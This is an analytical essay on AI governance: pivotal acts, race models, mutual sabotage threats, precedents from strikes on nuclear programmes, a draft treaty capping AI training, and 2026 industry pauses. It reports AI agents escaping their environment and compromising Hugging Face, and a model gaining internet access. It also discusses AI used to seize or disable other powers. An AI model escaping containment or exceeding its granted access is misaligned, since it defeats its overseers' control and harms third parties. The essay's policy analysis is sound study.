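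In 2022 Critch was reassured that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to think this way. By 2025 a similar idea had become a possible policy for states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project", in which the American government races to build advanced AI and takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. The description is based on scenarios from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The project would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, avoid building a misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and keep its own leaders from seizing power. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of a bad lock-in as high.

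### How hostility affects a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much hostility between developers might matter. In the model, n teams race to build an AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI then causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and consider a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe if e is 1.

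Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (n × e),

or the teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and μ at 1, an enmity of 0.5 gives full safety and no risk. If enmity rises to 1, s falls to 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. A laboratory that is known to be planning an attack on its rivals gives them a good reason to dread its victory, and so pushes e towards 1.

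The model also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know every team's capability. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in each case when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

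Knowing how far along rivals are raises the risk, because a team will drop its precautions to catch up if it is behind or to keep its lead if it is only just ahead. Hostility between teams adds the most risk when there are few of them. With five teams, the race is already so dangerous that more hostility adds less.

The percentages depend heavily on μ, which measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2, even two completely hostile teams take every precaution when neither knows its own or the other's capability. Nobody knows the right value of μ for AI, so the model supports the direction of Critch's argument but can't show how large the effect is.

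One forum user's simple game shows another way a plan to stop everyone else can encourage racing. In the game, a rival is going ahead with an AI that has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. If both sides would run their own AIs, joining the race adds a second chance of catastrophe, which is a reason to stay out. But if the winner would immediately stop everyone else, only one AI would ever run, so joining adds no danger and offers an even chance of being in control.

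Suppose two sides are equally likely to win a race to build an AI, and each AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A side values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.7 and a catastrophe at −1. Staying out is worth 0.36. Joining is worth 0.18 if both AIs would run, but 0.48 if the winner stops the loser. The prospect of a pivotal act therefore gives a side that would have stayed out a reason to compete. If the winner stops the loser, the total risk is still 20 percent when both sides compete, but the game leaves out haste. Two competing sides have more reason to hurry than one, which could raise the risk.

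### The step from danger to force

Critch heard the same argument for forcible pivotal acts from dozens of people. It has three steps:

1. Advanced AI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe one lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

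He accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, because it assumes that the group must do everything itself. Before a company has an AI that could shut down its rivals, it will probably have other AIs that can do surprising things. It could demonstrate these abilities to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and the outsiders could then help regulate AI.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to forcibly disable hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building a dangerous one. But he doesn't want AI developers to plan or build these methods, and would rather many institutions each contributed a part.

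The second step is also open to doubt. A commenter under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked why a safe AI with a lead couldn't protect people while other projects kept running. It might deploy vaccines against engineered viruses, threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people, or help rivals reach compromises. But the commenter acknowledged that safety takes time and money, so a careful project may not keep its lead over careless ones.

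### Whether governments would do better

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that governments had already seen frightening demonstrations in another field and had done too little. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them. There were plenty of ideas for regulating it, but the world had not banned it. Wentworth thought it should be much easier to ban than dangerous AI, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and there is no giant economic incentive to do the research. Yudkowsky made the same point more bluntly and told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first.

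Wentworth also criticized Critch for listing the faults of unilateral action without comparing it to joint action. He argued that defenders of joint action must show either that a unilateral act is bad enough to justify accepting a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for one would barely lower that chance compared with joint action. Critch objected that Wentworth was ignoring the harm done by intending to carry out the act. Wentworth saw the point but stood by his criticism. He said that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react.

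Wentworth is right that a list of faults can't settle a comparison, but two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, is an extreme estimate of the difference. If a unilateral attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, joint action would have at most a 0.1 percent chance. Many people who expect governments to fail would not be that sure.

The side effects can also cancel a large advantage in the chance of success. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent and a unilateral plan has a 10 percent chance of removing it, which lowers the overall risk by 5 percentage points. If the fear it causes adds 5 points of risk in the other 90 percent of cases, that raises the overall risk by 4.5 points, leaving a net reduction of only half a point. A joint effort with no such side effects would achieve the same reduction with a 1 percent chance of success.

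Other commenters doubted that virus research is a good guide to how governments would respond to AI. One pointed out that the American government had already begun a costly and unprecedented policy of denying AI chips to China, but had done nothing comparable for dangerous viruses. Another suggested that governments don't feel threatened by such viruses because the Covid-19 pandemic, though terrible for people, mostly made states stronger. Steven Byrnes, another participant, accepted that one example might prove little, but he still wanted an explanation of why governments that funded risky virus research would respond helpfully to AI.

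The chip controls are only a partial counterexample to his argument. They show that a government will sacrifice a lot to slow down a rival, but not that it will restrain its own companies. The virus example is also slightly weaker now, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until new rules were ready. But the pause applies only to American public money, and it came more than five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

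Wentworth also replied to people who find pivotal acts villainous. Wentworth thought that anyone who could release a harmless virus that made everyone immune to all other viruses obviously should, since many people would die while waiting for official approval. The comparison assumes that the virus works as intended. A government that detected an unknown virus spreading through its population could not know that it was harmless, and would have strong reason to fight it. It would be in the same position if a foreign AI began to disable its data centres.

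### The day after

One participant in the same discussion asked what a team should do after melting the world's GPUs. Every government would see the team as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. Governments would then rebuild the factories in a more hostile world, with a stronger reason to race. To prevent this, the team would need an AI that could defeat every country's armed forces, and it would probably have to take over governments or persuade them to cooperate. Building an AI that could do all this safely might not be much easier than solving alignment completely, even though the point of a pivotal act was that a task AI would be enough.

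Another participant replied that military strength might not be strictly necessary. An AI might use propaganda to keep governments from becoming angry, or make tiny machines that did little except destroy GPUs and were extremely hard to get rid of. The participant offered these as examples of the range of possibilities, not as realistic plans.

The questioner doubted both, arguing that persuading every government on Earth to accept the act would amount to governing them, and that engineers would find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU. If the team could recall the machines, governments would also have a reason to capture the team and force it to do so, but if nobody could recall them, there would be no way to correct a mistake such as an attack on hospital equipment.

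Yudkowsky, too, admits that he doesn't know how to solve the political side of the problem. When asked whether a major government would back the team, he answered that no owner of a leading laboratory, and no government of a country where such a laboratory is based, seemed likely to knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. He found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore. The questioner thought Singapore would be too weak, because larger states would want to seize the AI and the team, and Singapore would face enormous pressure for destroying so much of other people's property.

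One answer is that few states would threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt any object on Earth. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that an AI able to find and melt GPUs safely could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. This might well protect the team, but the team would then need the power to defeat the world's armies, and other states would have to trust it never to use that power for anything else.

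The team might not even get as far as the act. Another commenter, with experience of engineering projects, argued that thinking of a solution is less than 1 percent of the work. An AI might design a new machine very quickly, but people would still have to order parts, build factories and find out why the first version failed. Even before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, standard electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive. Employees would talk, competitors would notice, and the nearest government would have months to take over the project. This is a good objection to a company that starts with only an AI, but a much weaker one to a state that already has missiles and an intelligence service.

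If a state destroyed foreign chips and kept its own, every rival would conclude that it was trying to dominate them. It could make its peaceful aim more believable by destroying its own chips as well, or by letting foreign inspectors confirm that it had none. But it would then give up much of its economic and military advantage just when it most needed to defend itself.

### Threatening sabotage in advance

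Rivals who expect a pivotal act can try to stop it beforehand. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state can't safely let a rival make a bid for AI dominance. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of its AI, it can dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the AI may kill everyone. Either outcome gives other states good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks and going as far as military strikes on data centres if those fail.

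"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other. The paper argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, the paper suggests that states say clearly which actions they would respond to and how, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow some inspection. If the threats work, nobody has to carry them out, and all sides develop AI more slowly.

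This is a problem for AI enforcement, because a state that announced its intention to control all other AI development would be making the kind of bid that, according to MAIM, rivals will sabotage. Even if it kept this intention secret, its rivals could still see the data centres where it would have to build the AI.

Barnett and Scher call the same situation "Threat of Sabotage". They worry that it may not stay stable, because states must be able to see each other's projects well and disrupt them reliably. Both conditions probably hold while advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but they may not last. Each project's security must also be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival states to spy on the project and sabotage it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. For their preferred plan,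 an internationally agreed halt, they rate both risks as low.

Threatening to attack a rival's AI project differs from nuclear deterrence in several ways. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no instrument can detect when an AI project becomes too dangerous to tolerate. A state that waits too long may lose everything, so it has a reason to strike early on weak evidence. Nuclear powers deter attack by threatening to destroy the attacker's society, but a state that loses a data centre can build another, perhaps underground. A missile strike on American or Chinese soil could also lead to nuclear war, so a rival may doubt that anyone would order one.

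Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Much of their case is that the alternatives are weak. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a perfectly clear line, since nuclear powers have lived with vague ones. That is true, but those powers have had decades of practice, and AI may change a great deal in a year.

Work from 2026 gives some support to both sides. Epoch AI's tracking of Huawei's data centre shows that outsiders can follow the growth of a large site. But in Gan's model, deterrence gets harder to maintain as computing power grows. MAIM might therefore allow time for negotiations, but it is unlikely to hold for the decades that Scher and colleagues prepare for.

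Deterrence requires rivals to know how advanced each other's projects are, but in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, that knowledge makes a close race more dangerous. More spying helps only if governments use what they learn to deter their rivals, and it does harm if they merely speed up their own projects.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

States have several times destroyed a rival's equipment to try to stop it from getting a dangerous technology. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France but not yet started up. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no nuclear weapon when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Inspectors then dismantled its nuclear programme. Supporters of the strike therefore regard it as a lasting success.

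Many scholars dispute that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor was a success. Dan Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that the reactor was badly suited to making bomb material, so destroying it can't have delayed an Iraqi bomb by much. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used Iraqi sources to reconstruct the attack's effects. Before it, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb, without a dedicated programme. The attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Its technical route was slower and more difficult, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, said the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000, though other former members dispute much of his account.

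The attack slowed Iraq down technically but made it much more determined, so no single figure for the delay makes sense. Without the Gulf War, that determination might have outweighed the technical setback.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that American officials put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found little evidence for such a long delay, since Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the attacks.

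Iran replaced the machines and improved its security. It didn't go to war, perhaps because nobody had admitted responsibility and the worm had killed no one, but American officials blamed it for cyberattacks in 2012 on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Two capable states had spent years preparing an attack on one type of machine at a known site, and they disabled only about a tenth of the machines there. An attack on the world's AI chips would have to disable almost all of them, at thousands of sites and with much less chance of staying anonymous.

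Open attacks on Iran followed in June 2025, when Israel struck nuclear sites, commanders and scientists, and the United States then bombed the facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the main sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. The director of the CIA said rebuilding would take years, and the Pentagon later estimated the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could start enriching some uranium again within months.

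During the 12-day war, Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar. It then suspended cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attacks on Iran had destroyed equipment but left Israel and the United States knowing less about what remained. Analysts disagreed about whether the long-term effect would be to deter Iran's leaders from pursuing a bomb or to convince them that they needed one.

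### Applying the record to AI

All three attacks left the target with its knowledge and most of its experts, and gave it a reason to hide whatever it built next. Both points apply to AI, probably more strongly, because developers can copy a trained model in minutes.

Osirak, the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed, was a much easier target than AI would be. It was a single reactor in a country without nuclear weapons. AI chips are spread across many countries, including several with nuclear weapons, and smuggling alone may have supplied enough chips for thousands of small clusters. Iraq's neighbours didn't depend on Osirak, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI services and would want them restored.

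Destroying the advanced chip factories and their only supplier of lithography machines might delay AI for several years. But these are mostly in countries friendly to the United States, so an American government would have to attack its own partners, and a Chinese government would risk war with the United States.

Delays of one or two years also have a different effect in AI. Scher and colleagues put the gap between the leading American and Chinese developers at around six months, so a one-year setback to one country could easily change who is ahead. A state that wants to win the race would be strongly tempted to cause such a setback, but it would be much less useful to someone who wants nobody to build a superintelligence until it is safe.

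Halting AI development for long by destroying hardware would require repeated attacks. If each attack delays development by two years, a 20-year halt requires ten attacks. If each has a 5 percent chance of starting a major war, the chance of at least one war is about 40 percent. If each attack gains only one year, the halt requires 20 attacks and the chance rises to 64 percent. The risk per attack might fall if states grew used to the attacks, but it could as easily rise as they rearmed.

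Members of the monitored cap might also use force to disrupt a dangerous project in a country that stays outside it. Such an attack would be more like the Osirak strike than a war between superpowers, because most powerful states would already belong to the coalition. Those states would be less likely to condemn the attack, and inspectors could keep working in the member countries. But as after Osirak, the target may respond with a larger and better hidden project, and a small cluster is easier to hide than a reactor.

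Historical precedents are much less useful for predicting how rivals would respond to AI enforcement. A superintelligence might disable every rival project at once without killing anyone, which no air force could do, and the usual forms of retaliation might then be useless. The precedents apply better to the years before the superintelligence was ready, when its operators would have a visible project, worried rivals and no protection yet. Iraq was in a similar position when Israel bombed its nuclear reactor in 1981.

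## Judging whether agreement or smaller steps could do the same

Much of the resistance to a pivotal act comes from the fact that one company or state imposes it on all the others. If many institutions achieved the same result by consent, they would have less to fear from each other and less reason to retaliate. A single decisive change may also be unnecessary if many modest measures together make the danger small.

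### Sharing the work among many institutions

Critch calls the cooperative alternative a "pivotal process". His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution built this system and imposed it on everybody. But several companies could instead design and build the emitters, and each state could install them on its own territory. The process could still be pivotal by Arbital's broader definition.

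Critch thinks this would be safer because the world would change piece by piece instead of all at once. He also thinks it would be more practical, because no laboratory would alarm its rivals or have to hire people willing to attack them. He admits that it means solving many coordination problems and doesn't predict that humanity will solve them. He also asks readers to assume that the immune system would work, since the example still needs a lot of detail.

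Yudkowsky objected that Critch's proposal left out the frightening details. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He suspected the answer was a global dictatorship. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such acts are, and thought Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vaguer. Another commenter asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia. A false alarm could then look like an American attack.

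Yudkowsky is right that the finished system would need the same powers whoever built it. But states would be much less likely to fight a system they had consented to. China might accept emitters on its soil under its own control, but it would certainly not accept American ones.

The harder problem is a state that doesn't take part. Suppose that 20 states could host a dangerous project and that each has a 95 percent chance of installing the system. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 install it is only 36 percent. States influence each other, so the real chance could be much higher, but somebody may have to pressure the last few, and Critch's example leaves out who that would be.

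### Adding up partial reductions in risk

Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, thinks the search for single pivotal acts is misguided. In his view, aligned AIs could reduce the danger in several ordinary ways, none of which has to be decisive by itself. They could speed up alignment research and give convincing demonstrations of what an unaligned AI might do. They could also use up opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs have already repaired most software flaws and taken the easiest ways to make money online, a rogue AI will find it harder to get computers and funds.

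Small delays can also build on each other. If one measure delays dangerous AI by six months, and researchers use that time to develop another that adds six more, they may never need a measure that delays it by 20 years. This works only as long as each new measure takes effect before the last one stops working.

The obvious reply is that one uncontrolled AI may be enough to kill everyone. How strong this reply is depends on how dangerous a typical project would be. Suppose there are n developers, and developer i has a chance rᵢ of building an AI that causes a catastrophe. If these chances are independent, the total risk is

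1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ).

The table applies this to five developers.

| Risk from each developer | Total with no measures | All five halve their risk | Four remove their risk, one does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 41% | 23% | 10% |
| 50% | 97% | 76% | 50% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

If each project has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, partial measures are very valuable, even if one developer ignores them. If each has a 90 percent chance, which is closer to MIRI's view, the measures achieve almost nothing until they cover every developer.

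Christiano would probably reject the last column, because the developer who does nothing would be releasing its AI into a world full of capable aligned AIs. Whether those could contain it depends on how suddenly AI improves. If progress is gradual, the aligned AIs will be nearly as capable as the rogue AI and far more numerous. If one project goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few weeks, they will be too far behind to contain it, and only something as strong as a pivotal act could have stopped it.

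A cap on training would make such a leap less likely, so people who share Christiano's view have some reason to support one. On his view, even a modest cap would be worth having, whereas MIRI would consider it nearly useless if it allowed even one dangerous project.

### Who would run the monitored cap

The monitored cap is the most detailed plan for stopping dangerous AI by consent. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its only members at first. They would fund the coalition, set its policy and appoint a Director-General to run the technical staff. The Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council could dismiss them early.

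Other powerful states might negotiate for seats on the Council. The rest could recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years, and sometimes join the Council's discussions by invitation, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting who has the power to develop AI, and they expect a small council to adapt the rules faster than a large one. But nearly every state would still be expected to follow rules that two states could change.

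The two founding members would have to agree on any new policy, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. This has the strength of preventing either member from loosening the cap alone, but it also prevents either from tightening it alone. If the research limits failed, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink every year. The Director-General could lower the limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved, so a government that wanted to escape the cap could refuse to update it.

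Surprise inspections have the same weakness. A state would have 24 hours to open a suspected site to inspectors, but only if the whole Council had approved the inspection, so China and the United States could each block any inspection on their own territory. The inspected state would also have a say in choosing the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

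Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting the United States and China each run an independent verification effort. Both would receive everything the technical staff learned and have inspectors at the declared sites. Each would still have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers to find the other's undeclared sites.

### Bringing in other states and stopping violators

Other states would have a strong commercial reason to join. Only members could own large clusters or make AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. A member could buy chips fairly freely but would need the Council's consent to buy the machines, so that it couldn't join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Non-members could still rent monitored computing power in a member country, although the coalition might stop this too.

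Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing one. They don't count Taiwan as a party to the treaty behind international nuclear inspections, but it still lets inspectors into its facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

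If a member suspected another of cheating, it could demand an explanation within five days. If the Council then found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage and seizing chips to military strikes on AI hardware. They would need credible evidence and would normally have to try measures such as sanctions and visa bans first. They would have to say publicly what would make them stop, and could not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government.

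A member could take such action without asking the Council. This is necessary because the United States and China could otherwise each veto action against itself. But it also lets either country decide alone that the other's project justifies an attack. The Council would review the attack afterwards, and the attacker could presumably block a finding against itself.

Members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise while another bombs its data centres. Between the United States and China, the agreement would therefore work much like the mutual threats of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, although both sides would know more about each other's projects. The threat would be much easier to carry out against a small state.

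A state that never signed would face the same actions, although international law doesn't normally let a treaty impose duties on a state that hasn't accepted it. Scher and colleagues appeal instead to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers future attacks. Applying it to a data centre that might one day produce a superintelligence would require a very broad reading. A UN Security Council resolution would be a much better legal basis. The United States and China would have to win enough votes to pass one, but only three other members could veto it.

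For states outside the coalition, the cap is also a unilateral act, because nobody would have asked for their consent. But they would lose much less than if somebody destroyed their chips.

### Leaving the agreement and ending it

A member could leave after 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During those months it would have to hand over or destroy all its clusters above the limit and its advanced chip-making machines. After it left, the others could still attack any dangerous project it started.

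These terms would make leaving almost pointless for most countries, but much less so for the United States and China. A superpower that had decided the agreement threatened its survival would be very unlikely to give up its chips, and only the other superpower could try to force it to. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, but leave these out of the draft. A government might well refuse to sign an agreement that let a rival switch off its AI industry.

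In the paper accompanying the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders may want reliable alignment methods, controls on misuse, and solutions to mass unemployment and the concentration of power before they lift the restrictions. The draft itself sets no test for ending the cap. Both Council members would have to agree to end it, so neither could rush into superintelligence without breaking the rules. But a country that expected to lose the race afterward could keep the cap in place long after alignment was solved.

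None of this matters unless the two governments want an agreement. Scher and colleagues say plainly that the political will does not exist, but they think leaders would find it if they understood the danger. They also sketch a path that could start without it:

1. The two countries make a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks.
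2. They set up secure communication channels, tell each other about their most consequential systems once a year, and give notice of very large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them.
4. They put the full agreement into force.
5. They use the time to work on alignment and the other problems.
6. They build superintelligence safely.

They present this as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The early steps require little sacrifice and would be useful even if the later ones never happened. But they wouldn't prevent anything by themselves, since a country can announce a dangerous training run in advance and then carry it out.

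### Capping the use of AI as well as its training

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants a broader cap that a country could adopt domestically first. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI or to run one. The limit on running AIs would fill a gap in the draft agreement, which mainly limits training, by keeping AIs from operating too quickly. A model that is safe when it answers one question at a time might be dangerous if it could think thousands of times faster than people.

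Governments would enforce these limits through law and security features in the chips, similar to those in modern phones. Aguirre thinks this is practical because only a few companies make specialised AI chips. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad ability and superior intelligence. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection, which would give companies a financial reason to build tools rather than independent agents.

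One country could pass a liability law next year without other countries' agreement. But if only the United States passed one, its companies would slow down while companies elsewhere continued, and its lead over China was only about six months. Aguirre accepts that containing AI for longer would take international agreements. His plan also needs chips with reliable built-in controls, which Scher and colleagues expect to take years to develop, so inspectors would have to check compliance at first. He, too, thinks the main thing missing is political will, and he expects it to come from people realising what AI developers are doing.

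### What nuclear and chemical treaties have achieved

Scher and colleagues borrow many of their rules from arms control. They warn that these precedents show that states can agree to such rules, but not that the rules will work for AI. Nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention are the two closest models for a worldwide cap.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI agreement |
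|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a suspected site | The agency asks, and the state has to agree | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object | Needs approval from both the United States and China |
| Notice before leaving | 3 months | 90 days | 12 months |
| What a leaving state must give up | Nothing in the treaty | Nothing in the treaty | Its large clusters and chip-making machines |
| Best-known cheats | Iraq, North Korea | Syria | |

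The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and IAEA inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. They have been much less successful at finding what states don't declare. Iraq belonged to the treaty throughout the 1980s and expanded a secret nuclear programme after the Osirak attack, but inspectors didn't discover the programme until Iraq had lost the Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared material, but the rules apply only in countries that accept them.

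Even when inspectors become suspicious, a country may still build a bomb, as North Korea did. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two sites that it thought were connected with hidden plutonium, and North Korea refused. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and, like North Korea, have nuclear weapons. Four such countries are far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, so the treaty has probably done a great deal of good. But four failures of a cap on superintelligence might be as bad as having no cap. The failures would also come much faster. North Korea took more than three years from leaving the treaty to its first nuclear test, whereas a large hidden cluster could complete a training run far over the draft's limit within months.

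Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member used this right in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared a demand in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. An inspection power can deter cheating even if nobody uses it, but a state may come to assume that nobody will ever use it.

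Syria joined the convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening to attack it for using chemical weapons. International teams removed and destroyed the stockpile it declared. Investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in further attacks, and in 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights. The convention got rid of most of Syria's weapons without a war, but the inspectors could not be sure they had seen everything.

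The draft AI agreement has better withdrawal terms than both treaties. Its inspection terms are weaker than the chemical convention's, because a suspected state that sits on the Council can block an inspection by itself. Adopting the convention's rule, which requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection, would help, though only if the Council had many more members. With two members, a three-quarters vote would need both, so neither could stop an inspection that the other wanted.

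The supply of chips is easier to control than that of nuclear or chemical material because so few factories can make them, but their past use is harder to check. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, whereas a chip carries no physical trace of what it computed. An AI agreement would therefore depend more on continuous monitoring and less on occasional visits.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

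Nothing companies or governments did in 2026 came close to a pivotal act. Several steps could prepare for one, especially US-Chinese contacts and work on verification.

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world might need the option to buy time.

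The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the employees did not ask anyone to stop or pause. Fortune (2026) describes their wording as careful and slightly vague. That wording probably helped them win so many signatures. The tools they want are much the same as those a monitored cap would need, so a government that granted their request would be better able to agree on a cap, even if it had no plans for one.

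The American government had already shown that it could suspend or delay particular models. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These measures restricted who could use finished models but did not stop anyone from training the next ones.

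OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment in August and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki wrote afterwards that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

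The pauses show that a leading company can stop when it is worried enough, and they gave OpenAI time to improve its containment, but its competitors could carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this difficulty, with many developers seeing a need to slow down but none able to risk doing it alone. To address this, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called in September for all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI that third parties could verify, and to do so without waiting for governments.

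The most prominent plan came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and democratic governments to help industry control the pace. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

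Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, saw competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. At the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

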